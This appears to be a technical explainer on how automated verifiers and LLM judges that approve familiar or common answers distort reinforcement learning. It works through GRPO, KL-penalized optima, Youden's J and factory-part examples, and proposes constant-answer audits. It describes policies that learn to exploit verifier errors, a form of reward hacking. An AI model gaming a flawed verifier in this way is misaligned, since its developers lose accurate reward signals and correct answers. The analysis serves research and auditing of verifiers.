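# When automated verifiers approve likely answers instead of correct ones

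## What it means to approve an answer because it is likely

People who train or test an AI system need to know which of its answers are right, but the system produces far more answers than people can read, so they use other programs to grade them. An automated system that scores or approves answers is called a verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the answer, for instance by running a program against a suite of tests. Model-based verifiers, commonly called LLM (large language model) judges, are language models that read an answer and give a verdict. Reward models, which learn a score from human preferences, are also verifiers, as are automated fact-checkers, which compare a claim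 with evidence and return a label such as "supported".

A verifier can approve an answer because similar answers are common, familiar or expected, while hardly checking whether this one is right. A working name for this fault is prior-driven approval. It is easy to miss because such answers are usually right, so a verifier with the fault is right most of the time, and someone who checks a sample of its verdicts will tend to be satisfied.

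### The verifier as a source of reward

The fault matters most when the verdicts are used for training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to a question. The policy samples answers, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Often the verifier also receives a reference answer, which serves as the standard of correctness. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, describe this kind of grading as a function that takes a question, a reference and a candidate answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". They hold that an ideal judge follows the reference even when it conflicts with the judge's own knowledge.

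A widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy produces a group of $G$ answers, and the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces it. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

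$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the verifier approves six of eight answers (reward 1) and rejects two (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each approved answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. The update makes the approved answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The method is attractive because the group average replaces a second network that older methods had to train to estimate how good an average answer would be.

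The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish verifier reward from true reward in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Verifier reward is the average score from the verifier in use, which the policy learns to maximize. True reward, which they call oracle reward, is the average score a perfect verifier would have given. GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out, including answers it accepts by mistake.

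### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it approves. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it approves. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is the difference:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats J as the net discriminating power of a checker. At J = 1, the checker approves every correct answer and no incorrect ones. At J = 0, it approves both kinds equally often, so an approval carries no information about correctness. Below zero, it approves incorrect answers more often than correct ones. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, and approved no incorrect ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model in the same survey rejected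 16.2% of correct answers on that benchmark and approved 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50.

Both rates depend on the policy as well as the verifier, because each is a share of a set of answers that the policy generated. They can therefore change when the policy changes. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are independent of the question and the answer once correctness is fixed, so their rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on what the question or the answer contains, such as a keyword, and a policy can learn to trigger them. Prior-driven approval is systematic because the usual answer triggers it, and most policies can produce that answer from the start.

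### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule makes the fault precise. Let $H$ be the proposition that an answer is right in the case at hand, and let $E$ be whatever the verifier finds when it examines the case. The odds of $H$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In logarithms the rule is a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\lnot H\mid E)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} + \log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \lnot H)}$$

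The left side is the posterior, which is how probable the answer is after the examination. The first term on the right is the prior, which is how probable the answer was before. The last term is the evidence, which is how much more probable the findings are if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* counts all three in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds.

In a factory where 80 of every 100 parts have no defect, the answer "no defect" has a base rate (the share of cases for which it is right) of 80%. It is also the modal answer, the single most probable one. Before anyone looks at a part, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of "no defect", or 2 bits. Then an inspector who is right 85% of the time, on sound and defective parts alike, reports a defect. A defective part is about 5.7 times as likely as a sound one to produce that report (85/15), so the report is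 2.5 bits of evidence against "no defect". The total is half a bit against "no defect", which makes "defect" the more likely answer.

In a verifier with the fault, the evidence term is close to zero. It approves "no defect" at +2 bits and rejects "defect" at −2 bits for every part, whatever the part looks like. There is a neat way to state this with the error rates. Hold the answer fixed, and compare the cases where it is right with the cases where it is wrong. If the verifier approves it equally often in both, then J is zero for that answer. The likelihood ratio of an approval, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives as the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, is then 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. (This is why auditors sometimes submit one constant answer to every question.)

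It is reasonable for a verifier to have a prior. Arbital gives the example of screening blood donors for HIV in a population where about 1 in 100,000 carries it. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by roughly 500, but the donor's chance of being infected is still below 1%. A screener who ignored the prior would needlessly alarm many healthy donors.

The case is harder if the factory's inspector is right only 75% of the time. A report of a defect would carry about 1.6 bits of evidence, too little to overturn a prior of 2 bits, so a perfectly rational verifier with only those reports to go on would approve "no defect" for every part. It would be right about 80% of the time, against 75% for a verifier that simply followed the inspector. A verifier can therefore make the best possible use of weak evidence and still return the same verdict in every case. Such verdicts are fine for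 betting on the next part but useless as a reward, because a policy would gain nothing by inspecting the part.

The prior can also contaminate the evidence term. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines judges that work as agents, running their own checks before they rule. A prior can influence which checks such a judge runs and how it interprets the results. The judge may stop at the first weak corroboration, or count an unresolved detail as a defect. Part of the apparent evidence is then the prior counted a second time. The paper suggests that a narrow executable check, such as a held-out test suite, leaves less room for this than evidence scattered across files, databases and web pages. That is an interpretation of differences between datasets, not a measured effect, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A prior can influence a language model at many points as it weighs an open-ended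 answer, but it cannot influence a program that only compares two strings.

### Where the prior comes from

An answer can be likely because it is frequent in a dataset. Early studies of this looked at systems that answer questions about pictures, not at verifiers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models that learn from their training examples that plates tend to be white, and then rely on that more than on the plate in the photograph. According to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019), a system that says "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image or reading the rest of the question, scores 87% on those questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) tried to prevent this kind of shortcut by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. Every model it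 tested did significantly worse on the balanced set, which is good evidence that the models had been relying on answer frequencies. A verifier that learns from graded examples could take the same shortcut.

A verifier that is a language model may also grade from memory instead of by the reference answer. Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with other names and asked judges to grade by the new reference. In one of their examples, the judge marks "Lando Norris" as incorrect even though the new reference is Lando Norris. This failure does not depend on frequency in the dataset and can happen on a question that occurs only once. It resembles what psychologists call the content effect, where people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, "All dogs need water; all spaniels need water; so all spaniels are dogs" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because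 spaniels are dogs. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews decades of such results in people, along with recent ones in which language models tended to judge plausible conclusions valid regardless of the logic.

An answer's wording can be probable regardless of what it asserts. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or word fragment, that it reads. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured these probabilities for judges grading text from models in their own family and in other families. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the same family and −1.38 for other text, so tokens from the same family were about twice as probable on average. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the judges' preference for their own family. Whether familiarity causes the preference is unresolved, because something else could make a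 text both easier to predict and better.

In practice, these sources will often coincide. "No defect" may be the most frequent label, what a model has learned to expect of factory parts, and a smooth phrase. Separating the sources is still useful because they respond to different interventions. Rebalancing a dataset doesn't change what a judge has already learned, and a paraphrase can make a sentence less predictable without changing its claim.

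### Lucky guesses and verifier errors

A verifier that favors the usual answer can make two kinds of error. It can approve a usual answer that is wrong, which is a false positive, or reject an unusual answer that is right, which is a false negative. It may also approve a usual answer that is right but that the policy only guessed. In that case the verdict is correct, and the lucky guess is a weakness of the policy.

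Gupta and Joshi observe that judging an answer only by its final result is already a choice about what "right" means. A developer who wants valid reasoning would have to count approving a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive. The error rates in this section are based on final-answer correctness, which is the usual standard.

### One hundred parts

In the factory example, 80 of the 100 parts have no defect. Policy A labels every part "no defect" without inspecting it. Policy B inspects each part and labels it correctly 85% of the time, whether or not it has a defect. The verifier approves every "no defect" answer and rejects every "defect" answer.

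| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says "no defect", and the part is sound | 80 | 68 |
| Says "no defect", but the part is defective | 20 | 3 |
| Says "defect", and the part is defective | 0 | 17 |
| Says "defect", but the part is sound | 0 | 12 |
| True reward (right answers) | 80 | 85 |
| Verifier reward (approvals) | 100 | 71 |
| Verdicts that agree with the truth | 80 | 80 |
| True-positive rate | 80/80 = 1 | 68/85 = 0.8 |
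| False-positive rate | 20/20 = 1 | 3/15 = 0.2 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.6 |

Policy B is right about 5 more parts than policy A, but the verifier scores it 29 points lower. The verifier wrongly approves 20 of A's answers. It wrongly approves 3 of B's and wrongly rejects the 17 in which B correctly identified a defect.

Now suppose someone audits the verifier before training, using answers from a policy like B. The verdicts agree with the truth 80% of the time and J is 0.6, which looks reassuring. If training then turns the policy into A, J falls to 0 but agreement stays at 80%. The verdict is correct exactly when the part is sound, so agreement equals the base rate under any policy.

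*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found a weakness in plain agreement when comparing LLM judges with human graders on trivia questions. One small judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but scored only 59 out of 100 on Scott's pi, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. The factory verifier would score about 42 on B's answers and −11 on A's. A chance-corrected audit would therefore have raised some doubt before training, but would not have predicted a fall to nothing.

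A verifier that never looks at a part can still have a J of 0.6, entirely because of the base rate. A policy that tossed a coin for each part would, on average, produce the same 0.6. On each of the 80 sound parts, the verifier approves the right answer and rejects the wrong one, so J is 1, and on each of the 20 defective parts it does the reverse, so J is −1. The 0.6 is the average over all 100 parts, which GRPO does not use because it compares only answers to the same question.

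*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found something similar in real test suites for programming tasks. The suites were too accepting but still separated right programs from wrong ones on average. Close to half of the reward that leaked through them went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on particular tasks, which an analysis of the tests could identify in advance.

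## Why training on such verdicts favors the most common answer

Training can turn a verifier's mild preference for common answers into a policy that gives hardly anything else. How far it goes depends on the training objective. A standard one adds up the expected reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

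Here $y$ is an answer to one fixed question, $r(y)$ is the verifier's reward for it, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ is the policy after training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, which developers include so that the model keeps the abilities it had before training.

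The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Expanding $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and rearranging shows that the objective equals $\beta\,[\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)]$. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives every answer some probability, that the reward has an upper bound, and that the policy can represent any distribution. A real neural network satisfies the last condition only approximately.

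Because of the exponential, small differences in reward have large effects. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies it by about 22,000.

### Adding a reward for being common

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model a reward that mixes quality with familiarity. They had human raters in mind, and found in rating data that people do favor familiar text, but the algebra applies to any verifier. Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\alpha$ be the weight that the verifier puts on the prior. Leaving out noise, the reward is

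$$r(y)=c(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln\pi_0(y)}$ is the same thing as $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{c(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the starting policy's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which researchers call sharpening. If one wrong answer starts out twice as probable as another, a power of 2 makes it four times as probable and a power of 8 makes it 256 times as probable.

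The correct answer has the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ on its side. To see when that is enough, let $m$ be a wrong modal answer and $k$ the correct one, take the logarithm of the ratio of their final probabilities, and multiply by $\beta$:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(m)}{\pi^*(k)}=(\alpha+\beta)\ln\frac{\pi_0(m)}{\pi_0(k)}-1$$

The wrong answer ends up ahead if the right-hand side is positive. As the penalty goes to zero, that condition becomes

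$$\alpha\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(m)}{\pi_0(k)}>1$$

A wrong answer wins if it starts out more than $e^{1/\alpha}$ times as probable as the correct one. This threshold is about 150 when $\alpha=0.2$ and about 4.2 when $\alpha=0.7$.

Suppose a question has three possible answers with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last is correct. The verifier has $\alpha=0.7$ and the penalty is $\beta=0.1$, so the power is $1+0.7/0.1=8$.

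| Answer | Starting probability | Verifier reward, α = 0.7 | After training, α = 0.7 | After training, α = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal, wrong | 0.6 | −0.36 | 98.3% | 0.03% |
| Less common, wrong | 0.3 | −0.84 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Correct | 0.1 | −0.61 | 1.3% | 99.96% |

The modal answer starts six times as probable as the correct one. Raising that ratio to the eighth power makes it about 1.7 million to 1. Being correct reduces the ratio by a factor of about 22,000, so the modal answer is still 76 times as probable. Without the prior term, the ratio starts at only 6 to 1, and the same factor of 22,000 gives the correct answer nearly all the probability.

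The verifier gives the correct answer an extra point for being correct. This is enough to rank it above the less common wrong answer, which is only three times as probable. But the correct answer loses more points for being rare than it gains for being correct.

Weakening the penalty can help or hurt. At $\alpha=0.5$, a wrong answer wins in the limit only if it starts out more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as the correct one, so the correct answer would eventually win here. But at $\beta=0.1$ the modal answer still has 67%, because the penalty favors whatever was common at the start. Lowering $\beta$ would fix this case but make the case with $\alpha=0.7$ worse. A developer who sees only that the model is settling on a common answer can't tell which case applies.

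This derivation assumes that the verifier's prior matches the policy's own starting probabilities. If the verifier has a different prior $q$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,q(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\,e^{c(y)/\beta}$, and training moves the policy toward answers that are likely under $q$. The derivation also assumes that "an answer" means a short final answer. For long texts, differences in log-probability add up from token to token. If each of 200 tokens is, on average, 0.5 natural-log units more probable than in a rival text of the same length, the whole text has an advantage of 100 units, and any $\alpha$ above 0.01 would outweigh correctness. Zhang and colleagues fitted their $\alpha$ to log-probabilities per token, so their estimates can't be put directly into the condition above.

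### When sharpening helps

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) studies the extreme case, in which a model's score for its own answers is the only reward. If that score is the log-probability of the answer, the reward has no term for correctness, and training only sharpens the model, shifting probability toward the answers that were already most likely.

Sharpening can still improve accuracy. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) relates the change in accuracy to a gap, defined as the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. If $P$ is the accuracy at a given power, its derivative with respect to the power is $P(1-P)$ times the gap. In the three-answer example the gap is −1.56, so sharpening lowers accuracy. If the first answer were the correct one, the gap would be +0.97 and sharpening would raise accuracy.

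Over a whole dataset, pure sharpening moves accuracy toward the share of questions on which the policy's most common answer is right. If a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time on every question, sharpening would raise its accuracy to 100% without any outside information about correctness. Training on a model's own majority vote relies on this effect. A reward for being common can therefore look like a working verifier, and in a sense it is one on questions where the policy's most common answer was already right.

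### A calibrated verdict can be a bad reward

A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Calibration is usually desirable, and a judge without evidence about a case can achieve it only by using the prior. In the factory where 80 of 100 parts are sound, a judge that has not seen the part should score "no defect" at 0.8 and "defect" at 0.2.

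Used as a reward, these scores favor the less accurate policy. Policy A says "no defect" about every part and receives 80 points per 100 parts. Policy B, which inspects the parts and is right about 85 of them, says "no defect" 71 times and "defect" 29 times, and receives $71\times0.8+29\times0.2=62.6$. The judge's scores are also perfectly calibrated on A's answers, so if training turned B into A, an audit afterwards would show verifier reward and true reward both at exactly 80.

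Taking B's track record into account might improve the judge's scores, but it would still reward a policy for always giving the most common answer. B's "no defect" answers are right 68 times out of 71, or 96% of the time, and its "defect" answers are right 17 times out of 29, or 59%. A judge that used those two numbers as scores would be perfectly calibrated on B's answers and would give B an average of 0.85, which matches its accuracy. But a policy that then switched to answering "no defect" every time would score 0.96 per part while being right about 80% of the time. The 0.96 was accurate because B had looked at the part before answering, so the judge's calibration depends on how the policy chooses its answers.

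Even a well-informed, calibrated judge that inspects the parts itself can score policy A, which never inspects them, above policy B, which does. Suppose the judge's inspection errors are independent of B's, and it scores each answer by the probability it assigns to that answer after inspecting, ignoring who submitted it. Policy A still scores 80, because a calibrated judge's scores for "no defect" average out to the base rate however good its evidence is. Policy B scores about 71 if the judge's inspections are right 85% of the time, and overtakes A only once they are right about 96% of the time.

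*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, an accurate reward model will score the first slightly higher. A policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty will then give the first response every time, because maximization depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the gap. The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact maximum. It concerns preferences, where neither response has to be wrong, but the same thing happens with a judge who is 51% sure that an answer is correct.

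*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two ways a reward can be systematically tilted. When the reward should track objective correctness, the paper treats the tilt as a specification failure. When the reward comes from people's preferences, the tilt reflects the people who gave the feedback. The judge without evidence is the first kind, though its beliefs are fine and the mistake was using them as a reward.

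### Narrowing under a correct verifier

A policy can also become repetitive when the verifier makes no mistakes. Many questions have several correct answers, and a correct binary verifier gives each a reward of 1. As Dymetman points out, a policy that repeats one correct answer then gets the same expected reward as one that varies among all of them, so expected reward does not favor variety.

A KL penalty breaks the tie. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the starting policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled to sum to 1. In Dymetman's example, five answers start at 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. In the limit, those three have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. They keep the ratios they started with, and the wrong answers fall to zero even though they were the most common. With a prior term in the verifier and a power of 8, the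 second answer's lead over the third would instead grow from a factor of 1.2 to about 5.

This limit preserves only the variety that the starting policy had. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, training's target distribution tends to be concentrated already. Dymetman adds that a network that cannot represent the ideal distribution may do worse than the formula suggests, because lowering $\beta$ then drives it toward a few correct answers.

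The path of training also affects the result, since nobody trains to the exact optimum. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that with unlimited samples, the KL-penalized optimum never makes a correct answer less probable than it was at the start, provided all correct answers have the same advantage. Real training samples only a small group of answers, and correct answers that aren't sampled get no reinforcement. Once the model is confident on a question, the sampled answers gain so much probability that all the unsampled ones lose some, including the correct ones. Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on fixed feature vectors of Persian cat pictures and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". The classifier always ended up using just one of the labels. Early luck in sampling determined which one, and larger groups only delayed the outcome.

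Luck is not even necessary. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward, with no sampling noise. The policy keeps an adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the average reward, then

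$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Two correct answers have the same advantage $a$, but the more probable one comes up more often, so it gets a bigger update and becomes more probable still. Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential, which seems too strong when correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive 0. In that case, $a$ for a correct answer equals the remaining error rate, so the effect weakens as the policy improves.

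d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the narrowing on problems with many valid solutions, where a program could check both whether a solution was correct and which solution it was. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms in five domains, and recorded how often two correct answers to the same problem differed. That figure fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. Accuracy meanwhile held steady or improved.

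Unlike a verifier that approves answers because they are likely, a correct verifier gives a wrong answer no reward, however common it is, so the policy loses variety but keeps its accuracy. Increased repetition after training is therefore weak evidence of a bad verifier, and one has to check whether the repeated answers are right. Loss of variety can also combine with prior-driven approval. If a verifier approves both a common wrong answer and a rare correct one, the training algorithm treats them as equally good, which favors the wrong one because the policy already produces it more often.

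### What Youden's J predicts for random errors

The best-developed theory of imperfect verifiers assumes random errors, with one TPR for all correct answers and one FPR for all incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi show in one line what follows. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 or 0. The average reward that the verifier gives is then

$$\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the constant FPR drops out and the policy receives the true signal multiplied by $J$. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, which is always positive.)

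Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how training proceeds. Let $p$ now be the probability that the policy answers a given question incorrectly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version, with one correct and one incorrect kind of answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the error rate rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, the error rate falls toward 0, and if $J$ is negative, it rises toward 1. At zero the policy drifts. The size of $J$ affects only the speed. A verifier with $J=0.5$ needs roughly twice as much training as a perfect one to reach the same error rate. With a KL penalty, the error rate instead settles somewhere between 0 and its starting value if $J$ is positive, or between its starting value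 and 1 if $J$ is negative. In training runs with deliberately flipped rewards, Rad and colleagues saw the direction change at $J=0$.

This theory is encouraging because even a poor verifier has a positive $J$. It assumes that the verifier's errors are random, updates are small, there are enough samples for luck to average out, and the policy sometimes gives a correct answer to begin with. Developers can come closer to meeting the last three assumptions with more computation, but the first depends on the verifier, and a verifier that favors common answers violates it.

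### Why the prediction fails when errors depend on the answer

The theory predicts that policy B will improve, given the factory verifier's average $J$ of 0.6. But $J$ is negative on every defective part, so applying the theory to each part separately gives the correct prediction that B turns into A.

Working question by question is not always enough, though. In the earlier example, the answers had starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and verifier rewards of −0.36, −0.84 and −0.61. If the verifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts and approves anything above −0.7, it approves the wrong modal answer and the correct answer, and rejects the other wrong one. Its TPR is 1, and its FPR is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, because that is the modal answer's share of all wrong answers. $J$ for this question alone is therefore one third, well above zero.

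This verifier gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, so training can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most TPR/FPR, which here is 1.5. The correct answer's share rises from 10% to at most about 14%, and the modal answer has the remaining 86%. If the errors were random instead, the KL-penalized optimum would multiply the odds by $e^{J/\beta}$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. The correct answer would then have 76% at $\beta=0.1$ and 100% in the limit.

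Without a penalty, the outcome is worse, and training moves in the wrong direction from the first step. In the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, each answer's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.7, so the approved answers have an advantage of 0.3 and the rejected one has an advantage of −0.7.

| Answer | Probability | Fixed verdicts: advantage | Fixed verdicts: change in score | Random errors, same J: change in score |
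| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal, wrong | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Less common, wrong | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Correct | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The correct answer's score rises by 0.03 in both cases, but an answer becomes more probable only if its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average. With random errors, the average change is −0.012, so the correct answer becomes more probable. With fixed verdicts, it is +0.048, so the correct answer becomes less probable even though the verifier approves it every time. With endless training, the probability of the most common answer approaches 1. Rad and colleagues' analysis leads to the same conclusion if "correct" is replaced with "approved", because they show that among equally rewarded answers, the one with the highest starting probability comes to dominate.

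As the less common wrong answer disappears, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are the modal one, which the verifier approves, so the FPR rises toward 1 and $J$ falls from one third toward 0. When Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted near misses, the FPR rose close to 1 by about step 50. Rad and colleagues allow for rates that change over time, and say that their equation then gives the direction at each moment. That would repair the theory if all wrong answers were interchangeable, but in the three-answer example they are not, and the equation gives the wrong direction even at the start.

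Some evidence exists on how real verifiers compare with the random model, but it is less clear-cut than the algebra. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Gupta and Joshi found that errors on answers to the same question tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight answers. A verifier with answer-specific errors would produce such clusters, because the policy keeps submitting the same few answers. Differences in difficulty between questions would also produce them, and the paper does not separate the two explanations. Gupta and Joshi conclude, more narrowly, that correcting for a verifier's overall error rates does not guarantee a correct signal within each group. They also argue that a majority vote among several verifiers would not remove the clustering, since the errors that need to be independent are those on different answers to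 one question.

Programming tests offer a check on the theory's prediction that false positives die out when $J$ is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* followed three model families as they trained on test suites that were too accepting but had a positive $J$. In two of them, the share of false positives stayed flat, even in a continuation with twice as much training. It didn't grow, so these runs did not show the collapse seen in the three-answer example. The theory describes what happens eventually, and the runs may have been too short to show a slow decline. But a developer who relied on the positive $J$ to remove the false positives would still have had them when training ended.

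## Audits with constant answers and missing questions

A developer can check for prior-driven approval before training starts. A constant-answer probe submits the same answer to every question and records how often the verifier approves it. Since the answer never changes, the verdicts can track correctness only if they depend on the question. An input-removed probe hides or shuffles the questions and records whether the verdicts change. Both probes require questions with known answers, but neither requires a policy.

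### How to run the probes

1. Choose three strings: the most frequent answer in the answer key, a rarer but still plausible answer, and something that could not answer any question, such as a lone colon. If the questions come in several formats, choose separately for each, since "yes" is not a plausible answer to "how many?".
2. Submit each string to every question and record the share that the verifier approves.
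3. Compare that share with the string's base rate.
4. Count the false positives for each string separately. Among the questions for which the string is wrong, how many does the verifier approve?
5. Take a set of ordinary answers, right and wrong. Remove the questions or swap them around, and compare the new verdicts with the old ones.

The factory verifier approves "no defect" for all 100 parts. Only 80 have no defect, so 20 of its approvals are false. The comparison below includes three other verifiers, one of which follows the inspector who is right 85% of the time. False approvals are in brackets.

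| Verifier | "No defect" | "Defect" | A lone colon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 80 (0) | 20 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Factory verifier | 100 (20) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Follows the inspector | 71 (3) | 29 (12) | 0 (0) |
| Approves everything | 100 (20) | 100 (80) | 100 (100) |

The factory verifier rejects a colon submitted as an answer, just as a perfect verifier would. A meaningless string tests only whether the verdict depends on the answer, and here it does. The verdict doesn't depend on the part, but an audit can reveal that only by submitting the same plausible answer for every part.

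The plausible constant isn't enough by itself either, because the factory verifier and the one that approves everything both approve "no defect" 100 times. The other two strings show which verifier is which. On tasks with many possible answers, the cleanest comparison uses the questions for which both plausible constants are wrong. A verifier that wrongly approves both equally often is probably lenient toward anything that looks like an answer, while one that approves the common answer more often is probably relying on its prior.

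Step 4 is necessary because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) audits verifiers before training by measuring their signed gap, the average verifier score minus the average true reward, and calls a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive. For a constant answer, the signed gap is the approval rate minus the base rate. The verifier that follows the inspector has a gap of −9 points on "no defect", so it looks too strict, but it wrongly approves 3 of the 20 defective parts. A verifier that approved 80 parts at random would have a gap of exactly zero, but it would make about 16 false approvals and have a Youden's J of about zero.

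A verifier's false-positive rate is hardest to measure precisely on the most common answer, because that answer is seldom wrong. In the factory, only 20 parts are defective, so only those can produce a false approval of "no defect". If a verifier approves that answer for 3 of them, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. An auditor can narrow this range by adding cases where the common answer is wrong.

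### Scoring a policy against the best constant

The same probes provide a baseline for judging a policy. Let $R$ be the policy's average reward and $C$ the reward of the best constant answer, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The skill score is

$$S=\frac{R-C}{1-C}$$

It is 1 for a policy that earns the maximum reward, 0 for one that earns as much as the best constant answer, and negative for one that earns less. Scott's pi has the same form, with the agreement expected by chance in place of $C$.

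Policy B in the factory is 85% accurate, but its skill score by true reward is only (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.25. By the factory verifier's reward, always answering "no defect" earns the maximum, so $C$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The calibrated judge that never sees the part gives that constant answer 0.8 and policy B 0.626. B's skill score is then −0.87, which would give a developer who saw it before training good reason to stop.

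A high $C$ can come from a lopsided dataset as well as from a faulty verifier. In the factory, $C$ would be 0.8 even with a perfect verifier. The comparison with the base rate in step 3 distinguishes the two causes. An auditor can try only some of the possible constants, so the true $C$ may be higher than the measured one, in which case the policy's skill score is too high.

### Judges that approve meaningless strings

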